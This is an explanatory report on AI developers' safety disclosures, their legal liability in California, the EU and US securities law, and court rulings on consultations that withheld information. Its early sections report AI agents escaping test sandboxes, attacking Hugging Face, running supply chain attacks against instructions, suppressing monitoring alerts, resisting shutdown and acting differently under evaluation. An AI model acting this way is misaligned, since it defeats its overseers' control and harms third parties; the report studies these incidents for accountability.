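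The exercise in which Astra went out of bounds was also based on recent incidents of this kind. An investigation can therefore show developers what they should have tested for, and they can then test later models for it before release. But an investigation comes after the harm, and it depends on someone noticing the incident and keeping the logs. Tests built on past incidents also miss failures that have not happened before. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that AISI calls finding such failures an urgent and unsolved problem.

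### A review checklist

A reviewer should start by saving dated copies of the system card, the framework and any launch summary, because companies edit all of them online. The reviewer should then look for the gaps listed in the table and ask the developer about each one, before launch if possible. The last column gives an acceptable explanation for each gap, because a gap does not prove that the developer is hiding something.

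| Gap | What to ask | Acceptable explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Missing test conditions | Which safeguards were on? Which tools did the model have, how many attempts did the testers make, and how long did they have? | The details would help an attacker, and a regulator has received them |
| No baseline | How did the previous model do on the same test? How did people do without AI? | The tester had no suitable access to the older model, and the developer says so |
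| Untested model version | Did the testers have the version that customers will get? What has changed since? | The changes are small, and the developer has repeated the most important tests |
| Unexplained change of threshold | What was the old threshold, and would this model have crossed it? | The developer published its reasons before it knew the model's results |
| Unnamed evaluators | Who did the testing, who paid for it, and could they publish without approval? | The evaluator needs anonymity for security reasons, and a regulator knows who it is |

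## What happens when a disclosure is false or incomplete

A developer that misleads people about a model's risks may face fines, court orders and claims for compensation. Courts have decided few such cases about frontier models. In the most important case so far, California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the company's public assurances about how it tests its models.

### California's case against OpenAI

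Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the suit in San Francisco Superior Court against the OpenAI Foundation and its business arm, OpenAI Group PBC. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state calls several kinds of assurance misleading. OpenAI allegedly told the public that:

- it had appropriate safeguards throughout the development of its products;
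- it monitored its models robustly;
- its sandboxes, the sealed environments in which it tests models, were strong enough to hold them;
- it ran experimental tests under strict control and with constant oversight.

The state alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models during testing, broke its own internal policies and carried on despite evidence that its sandboxes were too weak. In the weeks before the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI allegedly "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had already escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

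According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), OpenAI has acknowledged the attack and admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. The state adds that OpenAI told the Attorney General's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, more than it had made public. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautions that these are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The claims that OpenAI knew its sandboxes were inadequate and discouraged employees from speaking up about safety are still allegations, and no court has ruled on the case.

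The two sides also disagree about what OpenAI told the investigators. Bonta's office served a subpoena at the end of September. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri denied stonewalling and said the company had briefed the office several times (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). Both accounts could be true, since a company can brief officials many times and still withhold the documents they need to check what it told them.

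Pusateri also says the suit singles out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI company has found. Anthropic and Meta have reported break-ins by their own systems, and Bonta said in September that he was examining Anthropic too, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. But other companies' failures do not make OpenAI's assurances true. OpenAI may have a better defence in how those assurances were worded. A court could treat "appropriate safeguards" as an opinion, but OpenAI's own logs could disprove a claim of constant oversight. The state paraphrases the assurances in its introduction, so much will depend on OpenAI's exact words.

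### What California must prove and what it can win

The first claim relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. To prove a fraudulent practice, the state has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public. It does not have to prove that OpenAI meant to deceive or that anyone relied on the statements. OpenAI could therefore lose even if its staff honestly missed the warning signs.

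The second claim is public nuisance, which is conduct that unreasonably harms or endangers a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. This claim does not depend on any misleading statement, so it could succeed even if OpenAI had never described its tests.

The complaint's title page does not list SB 53. One likely reason is that SB 53 bans misleading statements only about catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly, so California would have had to argue that assurances about sandboxes concern catastrophic risk. The Unfair Competition Law has no such limit. It also covers unlawful practices, so the state could in principle use a breach of SB 53 to support its claim under that law.

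California wants the court to make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged misconduct, return money or property it gained unfairly, and pay $2,500 per violation for each defendant. An order would also require the company to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026).

The penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted each of 80 incidents once, the two companies would owe $400,000 in total. If it counted every misleading communication, they could owe far more. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court counted the deceptive materials the company had sent out about its pelvic mesh implants, and upheld penalties of about $302 million.

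The case could also produce the information California says it lacks. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence, could give a fuller account of what happened. If OpenAI settles early, the public may never see that evidence.

Private plaintiffs can use the same law if they have lost money or property. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four advocacy groups ask a court to restrain Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, but do not seek money. The groups will probably have to show that they spent resources because of the companies' conduct, not just that they oppose it.

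### Fines from the EU and orders from the FTC

In the EU, the Commission can fine a developer under Article 101 of the AI Act. It has to show that the developer, intentionally or negligently, did one of the following:

- broke a duty under the Act;
- ignored a request for information, or gave incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- refused access to a model for an evaluation;
- disobeyed a measure the Commission had required, such as a restriction on the model.

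The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit once turnover passes 500 million euros. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and let it respond. The company can then challenge the fine at the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

Under this article, a developer risks a fine for an incomplete answer even if every sentence in it is true. The rule most clearly covers replies to the Commission's requests, such as those it sent to OpenAI and Anthropic in November. If a developer left a bad test result out of a Model Report, the Commission might instead have to argue that the developer had failed in its duty to assess or reduce the risk.

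In the United States, an official confirmed in September 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating the AI industry. The investigation does not mean the FTC has accused any company of breaking the law, and Myrow notes that such investigations can take years. The FTC can order a company to stop a deceptive practice and accept years of supervision, without having to prove intent. It usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can seek more than $50,000 for each later breach of an order. A first order therefore matters mostly because it exposes the company to these penalties if it makes another false statement.

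Other states are investigating too. A coalition of 15 has demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Alabama issued its own subpoena in August.

### Claims by shareholders

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and raised 81.3 billion dollars from the offering, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Its new shareholders can sue over any safety statements that distorted the share price.

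The two main US rules, section 11 of the Securities Act and Rule 10b-5, differ in what investors must prove. Section 11 covers the registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares. Investors who can trace their shares to it need only show that it contained a material falsehood or omitted a required material fact, not that the company intended to mislead them. Rule 10b-5 could also apply to a system card or a blog post, but investors must prove that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly, that they relied on the statement, and that it caused their loss. Courts usually presume reliance if the shares trade on a large market.

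If Anthropic's shares fell to 10 percent below the offer price because of a test result it should have disclosed, buyers in the offering could claim up to about 8 billion dollars under section 11. But section 11 measures their loss from the offer price, and the shares rose well above it on the first day, so they could recover nothing for a fall that only wiped out those gains. They could still sue under Rule 10b-5 if a later statement had misled them.

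The risk section of Anthropic's prospectus (the part of the registration statement that goes to investors) runs to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). NDTV Profit's *97 Pages Of Doom* reports that Anthropic told investors its models had tried to resist shutdown in tests and had sometimes behaved differently when they seemed to recognise an evaluation.

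Protos' *Anthropic goes public in one of the largest IPOs ever* (2026) quotes a heading that begins "Our models have in the past behaved, and may in the future behave" and refers to misaligned behavior. The reference to the past is legally important because a federal appeals court held in 2023, in a case against Facebook, that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened.

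A long list of warnings can still give a poor sense of how serious each risk is. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company mentions existential risk only briefly, treats most alignment problems as ordinary ones and plays down the danger considerably. Investors would have to show that a particular sentence or omission misled them, which is much harder than showing that the tone was too calm.

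Chief executive Dario Amodei also promised on the day of the listing that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident its systems are safe, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). If the company later launched a model that its own safety staff did not trust, shareholders would probably quote this promise. They would still have to prove that it was misleading when he made it, because a company may change its plans. The same rules would apply to OpenAI if it listed its shares.

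### Claims by customers

A customer can sue for breach of contract if the developer promised something specific, such as a tested failure rate, and did not deliver it. The customer does not have to prove that the developer was careless. But contracts often cap compensation, and many customers have only standard terms that promise very little.

Customers can also sue for misrepresentation. In California, they must show that the developer made a false statement of fact and either knew it was false or had no reasonable grounds for believing it. They must also show that they reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. Daily Journal describes a business owner who is suing OpenAI for negligent and intentional misrepresentation because ChatGPT allegedly gave her faulty confidentiality agreements. OpenAI will probably argue that it was unreasonable to rely on a chatbot for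 legal work.

A bank that built a product on a model because of a claim in its system card could more easily show that it relied on the claim, especially if it had recorded why it chose the model. Its case would be weaker if the card had simply not mentioned the failure. A customer who complains about an omission generally has to show that the developer had a duty to speak, for example because it had disclosed only some of the facts or actively hidden the others.

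States can also sue on behalf of consumers. In June 2026, Florida filed ten counts against OpenAI and Sam Altman personally, including fraudulent misrepresentation, according to PPC Land (2026). The state alleges that OpenAI told users ChatGPT was safe while ignoring warnings from inside and outside the company, and it seeks up to $10,000 per violation. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported that at least eight states had sued over harm to chatbot users before California filed its case.

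### Claims over a missing warning

People injured by a product can claim that its maker should have warned them. In the Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), a user makes this claim under both strict liability and negligence. For strict liability in California, he has to show that the danger was known or scientifically knowable, that ordinary users would not have recognised it, and that the lack of a warning was a substantial cause of his injury. For negligence, he has to show that a reasonable company would have warned him. The court can award compensation on either claim.

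Courts have not settled whether a chatbot is a "product". In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against a chatbot company go ahead, but that early decision does not bind California's courts.

Failure-to-warn claims suit chatbot users better than victims of a cyberattack. If a criminal uses a model to shut down a hospital and a patient dies, the patient's family would have to show which warning the developer should have given, to whom, and how it would have prevented the death. Proof that the developer knew of the danger and told nobody could therefore help the family, while a dated email warning the hospital's software supplier could help the developer.

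The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes some claims easier. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A model already on sale by then stays under the older rules unless the developer substantially modifies it.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the loss of data that they do not use professionally. The claimant has to prove a defect, the damage and a causal link between them, but not that the developer was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires.

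If a claimant presents a plausible case, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The developer can defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Listing every possible danger is not enough to escape liability, because a product can be unsafe even if it carries a warning.

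### Whether the penalties deter

The table compares several penalties with the revenue of a hypothetical developer that earns 40 billion dollars a year.

| Penalty | Amount | Share of annual revenue |
|---|---|---|
| California's Unfair Competition Law, 80 violations by two defendants | 400,000 dollars | 0.001% |
| SB 53, one violation | Up to 1 million dollars | 0.0025% |
| Unfair Competition Law, same penalty as Johnson & Johnson | 302 million dollars | 0.76% |
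| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Up to 1.2 billion dollars | 3% |

Critics can fairly say that California's fines are too small to matter unless a court counts many violations. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion more than they spent in the first half of 2026. At that rate, the company would earn back the largest SB 53 fine for a single violation in just over an hour. Cases also take years, and a company may have released several newer models by then.

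Even an unlimited fine would not fully deter the worst outcomes, because a company cannot pay more than it has. The advocacy groups in the private Californian suit cite Anthropic's warning, in its amended prospectus, that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Victims of such an incident might recover only a small part of their losses.

However, a developer can lose more than the fine. A judge could make OpenAI secure its test environments before it runs certain experiments, and a few weeks' delay could cost more than most of the penalties in the table. Discovery can expose internal messages, and customers may leave. By early October, before California sued, OpenAI said it had strengthened safeguards across its research systems. That suggests the attack and the publicity changed its behaviour, though the company could also expect lawsuits.

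The case for deterrence is strongest for Article 101 and court orders, and weakest for SB 53 when a company breaks the law only once and hides it well.

### Whether liability makes developers say less

The main objection to punishing false statements is that a developer can reduce its legal risk by publishing less. OpenAI, for example, could have avoided part of California's case by never describing its sandboxes. The objection is weaker if developers can also be punished for failing to disclose.

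| Rule | Does it punish silence? | What it encourages |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Yes, if the Act requires the information or the Commission has asked for it | Complete answers to regulators |
| SB 53 | Yes, for required items; otherwise only if the omission misleads | The required items and few other claims |
| California's Unfair Competition Law and the FTC Act | Usually only if the omission misleads | Fewer and vaguer assurances |
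| Section 11 | Yes, for facts that the registration statement must include | Long lists of warnings |
| Rule 10b-5 | No, unless the silence makes a statement misleading | Saying less |
| Misrepresentation | Rarely, unless the developer has a duty to speak | Disclaimers |
| Failure to warn | Yes | More warnings |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Yes, because poor instructions can make a product defective | Better warnings and safer products |

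Some evidence supports the objection. California built its case partly on OpenAI's disclosures, including a report that the company's internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts. In the private suit, the advocacy groups quote the companies' public warnings as evidence that the companies knew of the danger. A company lawyer who reads these complaints may well advise engineers to publish less.

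But saying nothing did not protect OpenAI either. Bonta complains at length about what the company withheld, and the nuisance claim does not require a misleading statement. Anthropic's long prospectus suggests that liability can make a company say more when the law requires it to disclose risks and omitting one could cost it billions.

Specifying what a disclosure must contain reduces the incentive to stay silent, as does SB 53's protection for honest mistakes. A judge or regulator could also reduce the penalty when a developer promptly reports its own error, so that admitting the error would not always make its legal position worse.

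Developers can lower their risk by replacing broad assurances with facts they can prove, without disclosing less. The statement "We test our models under constant oversight" is false if monitoring stopped for one night. A safer statement would give the dates of the tests, the share of agent activity that people or software reviewed, and the number of known escapes. If the developer later discovers another escape, it should correct the number.

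## What courts do when a consultation withheld information

A court can cancel a public body's decision if the body consulted people about it but withheld information they needed to respond. Judges developed the rules in disputes over schools, medicines, legal aid and pipelines. The duties fall almost entirely on governments and public agencies. A private company, such as an AI developer, usually has to consult only where a statute requires it.

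### The four Gunning requirements

English courts judge consultations by four requirements. They are named after *Gunning*, a 1985 case in which a judge cancelled the London borough of Brent's decision to close two schools. The barrister Stephen Sedley had proposed them:

1. The authority must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage.
2. It must give enough reasons for people to consider the proposal and respond intelligently.
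3. It must give them adequate time.
4. It must conscientiously take their replies into account when it decides.

The Court of Appeal adopted the list in *Coughlan*, a case about closing a home for disabled people. The most authoritative statement is now the UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of Moseley) v London Borough of Haringey* (2014).

Most disputes over withheld information concern the second requirement. According to *Coughlan*, an authority must tell people clearly what it proposes and exactly why, in enough detail for an intelligent response. Because "consultation is not litigation", it does not have to publish every submission or all the advice it received.

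English law has no general duty to consult everyone a measure may affect. The duty usually comes from a statute, but it can also come from a promise or an established practice that gives people a "legitimate expectation" of being consulted. An authority that consults voluntarily must still do it properly.

How much a consulting authority has to explain depends on its audience and on what they could lose. The UK Supreme Court noted that members of the public, particularly those who are poor, need a more specific document than local councils do in order to respond. Fairness also requires more of an authority when it plans to take away a benefit people already have than when it refuses them a new one.

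### Leaving out the alternatives

In 2012 the government told English councils to design their own schemes for relief from council tax, a local tax on homes, and cut the funding for this relief by about 10 percent. Haringey, a borough in north London, proposed to pass the whole shortfall on to everyone who received the relief except pensioners. People who had been too poor to pay any council tax would now pay about a fifth of the bill.

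Haringey delivered a consultation document to 36,000 households, with a covering letter that presented lower relief as the direct result of the government's cut. Neither mentioned that Haringey could instead raise council tax, cut services or draw on its £76.8 million reserves. Yet 58 percent of English councils had absorbed at least part of the shortfall in other ways.

The lower courts thought residents could have worked out these alternatives themselves. The UK Supreme Court replied that residents could not have known why Haringey had rejected them, and that the consultation document implied the alternatives were irrelevant. Only about 20 of almost 1,300 replies suggested higher taxes or fewer services.

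A short passage would have been enough. Birmingham also planned to reduce relief, but told residents that keeping it at the old level would mean raising council tax by about 4.4 percent, cutting services, or both. The court called this presentation fair.

The judges did not fully agree on the reasons. Lord Wilson relied mainly on fairness to the people affected, while Lord Reed relied on the statute's purpose of letting the public take part in a decision about local finances. On Lord Reed's approach, an authority does not always have to describe the options it rejected, but must do so if people could not express a meaningful view without knowing about them.

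### Evidence that consultees could not test

In *Eisai v NICE* (2008), the missing information was a working copy of a computer model. The National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence (NICE) advises on which treatments the National Health Service should provide. It had used the model to conclude that three Alzheimer's drugs were not cost-effective for patients with mild disease. Eisai, which held the licence for one of the drugs, wanted to check the model.

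NICE sent a read-only version, so Eisai could look at the formulas and data but could not change an assumption and see how the result changed. For example, it could not test whether the drug would become cost-effective if its benefits lasted a few months longer. This kind of test, a sensitivity analysis, shows whether a conclusion depends on one doubtful number.

NICE argued that the model was confidential, that checking its quality was NICE's own job, and that releasing it would cause a two- or three-month delay, according to Casemine's *Eisai Ltd v. National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence*. The Court of Appeal found no duty of confidentiality and said one would be surprising, since the Health Secretary had commissioned and paid for the model. It took the delay more seriously but gave it little weight because the appraisal was already long. NICE had otherwise been very open,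 which the court thought helped its case but also hurt it by making the refusal to release the model stand out.

The court ordered NICE to give the working model to everyone it had consulted, not just Eisai, and allow them 42 days to comment, according to PharmaTimes' *NICE Aricept court ruling* (2008). The court did not cancel the existing guidance. Scrip's *UK Law Lords refuse NICE appeal in Eisai case* reported that NICE later accepted that it must release working versions of its models on request.

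Eisai knew that the model existed, but in the High Court's *The Law Society v The Lord Chancellor* (2018), the government had not mentioned its key analysis. The Lord Chancellor, the minister responsible for legal aid, paid defence solicitors partly by the number of pages of prosecution evidence, up to a maximum of 10,000. In 2017 he lowered the maximum to 6,000, saying that a 2014 ruling, *Napper*, had raised costs by allowing more electronic evidence to count towards the total.

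Officials estimated that the ruling cost £33 million a year, and chose the new limit of 6,000 pages because it would save roughly that amount. The consultation documents gave the total increase in spending and the expected savings, but not the £33 million or the method behind it. Solicitors therefore could not judge whether the limit was right.

The method was poor. Abigail Adams, an economist working for the Law Society, found two serious flaws:

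- Officials assumed that any rise in the cost per case came from extra pages. They ignored the length of trials and the number of defendants, although a case with a trial of at least 40 days cost £50,164 on average and other cases cost £1,502.
- Costs had already been rising before the 2014 ruling. The average cost of a trial rose by 16 percent in the year before it, so officials could not attribute the whole later increase to the ruling.

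Officials had also compared the wrong years by mistake. The government's own experts did not try to defend the analysis in court.

The government argued that solicitors were sophisticated readers who could have inferred that an analysis existed and asked to see it. The High Court found it "difficult to express in language of appropriate moderation" why this argument had no merit. The solicitors' expertise was a reason to disclose the analysis, because they could have found its mistakes. One solicitor had complained in his reply that the proposal had no empirical basis, and officials had not corrected him.

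The court set out four considerations for deciding whether withholding information makes a consultation unlawful:

- the nature of the proposal and its possible impact;
- how important the information was to the case for the proposal and to the final decision;
- whether there was a good reason to withhold it;
- whether withholding it deprived people of arguments that the decision-maker should have considered.

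The importance of a missing fact therefore matters, as it does for investors, but does not decide the case alone. Here all four considerations favoured the Law Society. The court cancelled the new limit both because the consultation was unfair and because no reasonable minister would have relied on the analysis.

The Lord Chancellor's department had lost a similar case four years earlier. It had refused to let people comment on two key reports about new contracts for legal defence work, according to Legal Business's *High Court rules Lord Chancellor acted 'unlawfully' in legal aid reform consultation*.

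### Information that came too late

In a 2003 policy paper, the British government said it did not support new nuclear power stations and promised "the fullest public consultation" before changing that position. In July 2006, after a consultation on energy policy, it announced that it supported them. Greenpeace sued. According to Thornton and Edwards in *Power hungry*, the promise gave Greenpeace and others a legitimate expectation that the government would consult them.

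Mr Justice Sullivan found that people could not have given an informed answer, because crucial information became available only after the consultation had ended. World Nuclear News' *Consultation ruled 'seriously flawed'* reported that this information concerned what new power stations would cost and what the government would do with the radioactive waste.

Sources differ on what the High Court ordered. Monckton Chambers' *Greenpeace Wins its High Court Bid* (2007) describes a declaration that the government broke the law, which does not itself cancel the decision. Chemistry World's *Will Britain ever build another nuclear power station* reports that the judge quashed the decision. The government accepted the ruling and promised to consult again.

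Greenpeace won under a demanding test, which a missing detail or a clumsy question would not have met. According to the extract in *Greenpeace Ltd v Secretary of State for Trade and Industry*, Sullivan wrote that with hindsight almost any consultation could have been better, and that a court should step in only if something went "clearly and radically wrong".

### Studies that US agencies kept back

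US federal agencies generally must publish a proposed rule and let the public comment before they adopt it. In *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., required them to publish the studies behind the rule too, although the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 does not expressly require this.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had limited the dust that new cement plants could emit, based on tests at existing plants. Manufacturers received the details of the tests only after the agency had issued the rule, too late to point out errors during the comment period. The court held that an agency may not base a rule on data that, to a critical degree, only the agency knows. It sent the rule back to the EPA, which had to respond to the manufacturers' criticisms.

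The same court applied this principle in *American Radio Relay League v. FCC* (2008). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had adopted rules for internet service over power lines, which amateur radio operators feared would interfere with their signals. The FCC relied on studies by its own staff but released them with passages blacked out. The court held that the agency could not rely on parts of a study and hide the rest, and required it to release the full text for comment.

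Judge Brett Kavanaugh, who now sits on the Supreme Court, disagreed in part. He argued that the 1946 act contains no provision on disclosing studies, and that a 1978 Supreme Court ruling forbids judges to invent extra procedures for agencies. His objection is serious, and the Supreme Court has not settled it. The principle still gives agencies a strong reason to publish their data with the proposal, because a challenger can otherwise keep the rule in litigation for years.

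### A company with a duty to consult

In Australia, a private company that wants to drill for oil or gas at sea must first submit an environment plan to the regulator, the National Offshore Petroleum Safety and Environmental Management Authority (NOPSEMA). While preparing the plan, the company must consult every person or organisation whose "functions, interests or activities" the work may affect. NOPSEMA can accept the plan only if it is reasonably satisfied that the plan shows the company did so.

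In March 2022 NOPSEMA, Australia's offshore petroleum regulator, accepted the energy company Santos's plan to drill in the Barossa gas field, north of the Tiwi Islands. Dennis Tipakalippa, a Tiwi Islander and member of the Munupi clan, sued in June. He argued that Santos had not consulted his clan, so NOPSEMA could not have been reasonably satisfied that the plan met the criteria for acceptance. A Federal Court of Australia judge set the acceptance aside in September (*Tipakalippa v National Offshore Petroleum Safety and Environmental Management Authority (No 2)* (2022)).

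Santos appealed, but in *Santos NA Barossa Pty Ltd v Tipakalippa* (December 2022), three judges of the Federal Court of Australia unanimously upheld the ruling. They held that the islanders' traditional connection to the sea was enough to bring them within the duty to consult, according to CommBar Matters' *Who must be consulted*.

Santos and NOPSEMA had argued that this reading made the rules unworkable, because a company might have to contact huge numbers of people individually. According to Holding Redlich, the judges answered that Santos could reasonably identify the people with a traditional connection to this part of the sea, and had many ways to contact them as groups. But two of the judges said that "superficial or token" conduct will not be enough, as quoted in Delic and Blight's *Santos' Pipe(line) Dream*.

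The first ruling concerned the regulator's decision, and the law firm Johnson Winter Slattery stresses that the judge did not find as a fact that Santos had failed to consult everyone it should have. This made little practical difference to Santos, because it could not drill without a valid acceptance. The gas field was a $3.6 billion development, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Santos loses appeal to resume development drilling at Barossa field* (2022). A company that does only the minimum the regulator seems willing to accept therefore risks a court later deciding that the regulator accepted too little.

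### Canada's duty to consult Indigenous peoples

In Canada the duty to consult Indigenous peoples comes from the constitution, and only the government owes it. The Supreme Court of Canada explained the duty in *Haida Nation v. British Columbia* (2004). The province had transferred a large logging licence on the islands of Haida Gwaii to the timber company Weyerhaeuser over the objections of the Haida, who had long claimed title to the land.

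The court held that a government must consult as soon as it knows that an Indigenous right may exist and is considering something that could harm it. The Haida did not have to prove their title first, which could have taken many years while the company cut down the forest. The government's duty depends on the strength of the claim and the seriousness of the possible harm. If the claim is weak and the effect minor, the government may only have to give notice, disclose information and discuss the concerns. For a strong claim and severe harm, it may have to let the community take part formally in the decision and then explain in writing how its concerns affected the result, though even then the community has no veto.

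Weyerhaeuser owed no duty to consult. In Canada, a government can have a company handle practical steps, such as holding meetings and sharing technical reports, but the government remains responsible if those steps are inadequate. Australia's offshore rules, by contrast, require the company itself to consult.

*Tsleil-Waututh Nation v. Canada* (2018) shows how a long consultation can still fail. The federal government had approved an expansion of the Trans Mountain oil pipeline. Officials met the affected First Nations many times, but the Federal Court of Appeal found that they had mostly taken notes and passed them on to ministers. They could not discuss changes to the project, and they wrongly believed that the government had no power to add conditions. They also disclosed their assessment of how seriously the project would affect each community so late that the First Nations had little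 time to challenge it.

The court cancelled the approval. Its second reason was that the official review had wrongly left out the extra tanker traffic at sea. Measured against the Gunning requirements, the consultation failed mainly on conscientious consideration, because the people who listened had no authority to change anything.

### When a court lets the decision stand

Winning a case does not guarantee a new consultation. In *Moseley*, the UK Supreme Court declared that Haringey had acted unlawfully but refused to order it to consult again. By then the scheme had been running for well over a year. The statute already required a new consultation if Haringey chose to revise the scheme, so an order would have mattered only if Haringey wanted to leave it unchanged. The judges considered an order disproportionate in that case. The scheme stayed in place for the poor residents who had been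 paying more under it since April 2013.

Since 2015 English courts have also had to refuse a remedy if it is "highly likely" that the outcome for the claimant would not have been substantially different without the breach, though they may make an exception for reasons of exceptional public interest. In the *Law Society* case, a government statistician ran a better analysis during the lawsuit and put the cost of the 2014 ruling at £27.8 million or £32.5 million, depending on the method. The government argued from these figures that the Lord Chancellor would have made the same decision anyway.

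The High Court did not admit this evidence, but it explained why the argument would have failed. Nobody could know what solicitors would have said if they had seen the original analysis, or whether officials would then have ordered a better one. More importantly, the Lord Chancellor had to consider the replies with an open mind, and judges should not guess what he would have decided with different information. If other courts follow this reasoning, an authority that withheld its central evidence will rarely be able to rely on the rule, which is better suited to cases where the missing information was marginal.

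American courts also ask whether the error caused any harm. The radio operators had to show they would have had something useful to say about the hidden passages. The Supreme Court made challenges to environmental reviews much harder to win in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). A federal agency had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of a remote part of Utah, after an environmental review of more than 3,600 pages. A lower court cancelled the approval because the review had not properly examined the effects of the extra drilling and refining that the railway would encourage.

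The Supreme Court reversed that ruling. It held that the agency did not have to study the effects of separate projects, and that judges must defer substantially to agencies on what a review covers. It added that even a flawed review does not necessarily justify cancelling an approval, unless there is reason to believe the agency might have decided differently.

An English court that is unsure whether the outcome would have been the same without the error can still cancel the decision, whereas under *Seven County* the same uncertainty may leave the approval in place. *Seven County* did not overrule *Portland Cement*, because it concerned how much an agency must study, not whether it may hide a study it relied on.

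### What happened after the rulings

Governments often went back, disclosed the missing information and made much the same decision again.

| Case | Later events | Original plan |
|---|---|---|
| *Portland Cement* (1973) | The EPA answered the criticisms and kept its limit; the same court upheld it in 1975 | Survived |
| *Greenpeace* (2007) | The government consulted again in 2007 and backed new nuclear power stations in January 2008 | Survived |
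| *Eisai* (2008) | The restriction remained until 2011, when a new review recommended the drugs for mild disease too | Survived for three years |
| *American Radio Relay League* (2008) | The FCC released the studies and in 2011 kept its rules with modest changes | Largely survived |
| *Law Society* (2018) | The Legal Aid Agency went back to the 10,000-page limit | Failed |
| *Tsleil-Waututh* (2018) | The government consulted again and approved the pipeline in June 2019; a court rejected a new challenge in 2020, and the expanded pipeline opened in May 2024 | Survived |
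| *Santos* (2022) | Santos consulted again, and NOPSEMA accepted a new drilling plan in December 2023; gas production began in September 2025 | Survived |

The challengers in most of these cases arguably won only a delay, which was a defeat for people who wanted to stop a project altogether. The Canadian government took almost ten months to approve the pipeline again, and Santos waited about fifteen months for a new acceptance.

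But the *Law Society* case ended differently, apparently because nobody was willing to defend the withheld analysis once outsiders could examine it. The government's plan for new defence contracts did not survive the 2014 case over the two withheld reports either. The Lord Chancellor dropped it in January 2016, though he had other reasons as well. Disclosure is most likely to change a decision when the withheld evidence is weak, and people cannot know whether it is weak until they see it.

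These cases probably also understate the effect of disclosure, because they involve authorities that were committed enough to their plans to defend them in court. If an authority publishes its analysis, learns of a mistake from the replies and changes its mind, nobody has a reason to sue. NICE's later practice of releasing its models on request lets manufacturers and patient groups check the calculations before NICE decides, so it may have mattered more than the outcome for one company's drug.

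## Consulting affected communities within a release schedule

A private AI developer can usually release a model without asking anyone outside the company. The frontier AI laws of California, New York, Illinois and the EU require reports, but none requires a developer to consult the people who would bear the risk. A developer that consults them anyway must schedule this around government access, a partner preview and several filing deadlines.

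### Who has a legal duty to consult

Data protection law comes closest to requiring a developer to consult affected communities. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), a company must carry out an impact assessment before it handles personal data in a way likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. Under Article 35(9), the company must seek the views of the people whose data it will handle, or of their representatives, "where appropriate". It may protect commercial interests and security while doing so. The British version, *Data protection impact assessment and prior consultation*, keeps the same wording.

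The company first judges what is appropriate, and it has a duty to consult only people whose data it handles. A developer that plans to train a model on its users' conversations might have to consult those users, but it would not have to consult the patients of a hospital that an attacker could use the model to shut down, because it does not hold the patients' data.

Article 36 requires the company to consult the data protection authority before it starts if the assessment indicates a high risk in the absence of measures to reduce it. In practice this usually means a high risk that the planned safeguards do not remove. If the authority thinks the plan would break the law, it has up to eight weeks to give written advice, and can take six more for a complex case. It must announce any extension within a month, and it can pause these deadlines while it waits for information. It can also use its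 enforcement powers, so the consultation could delay part of a launch.

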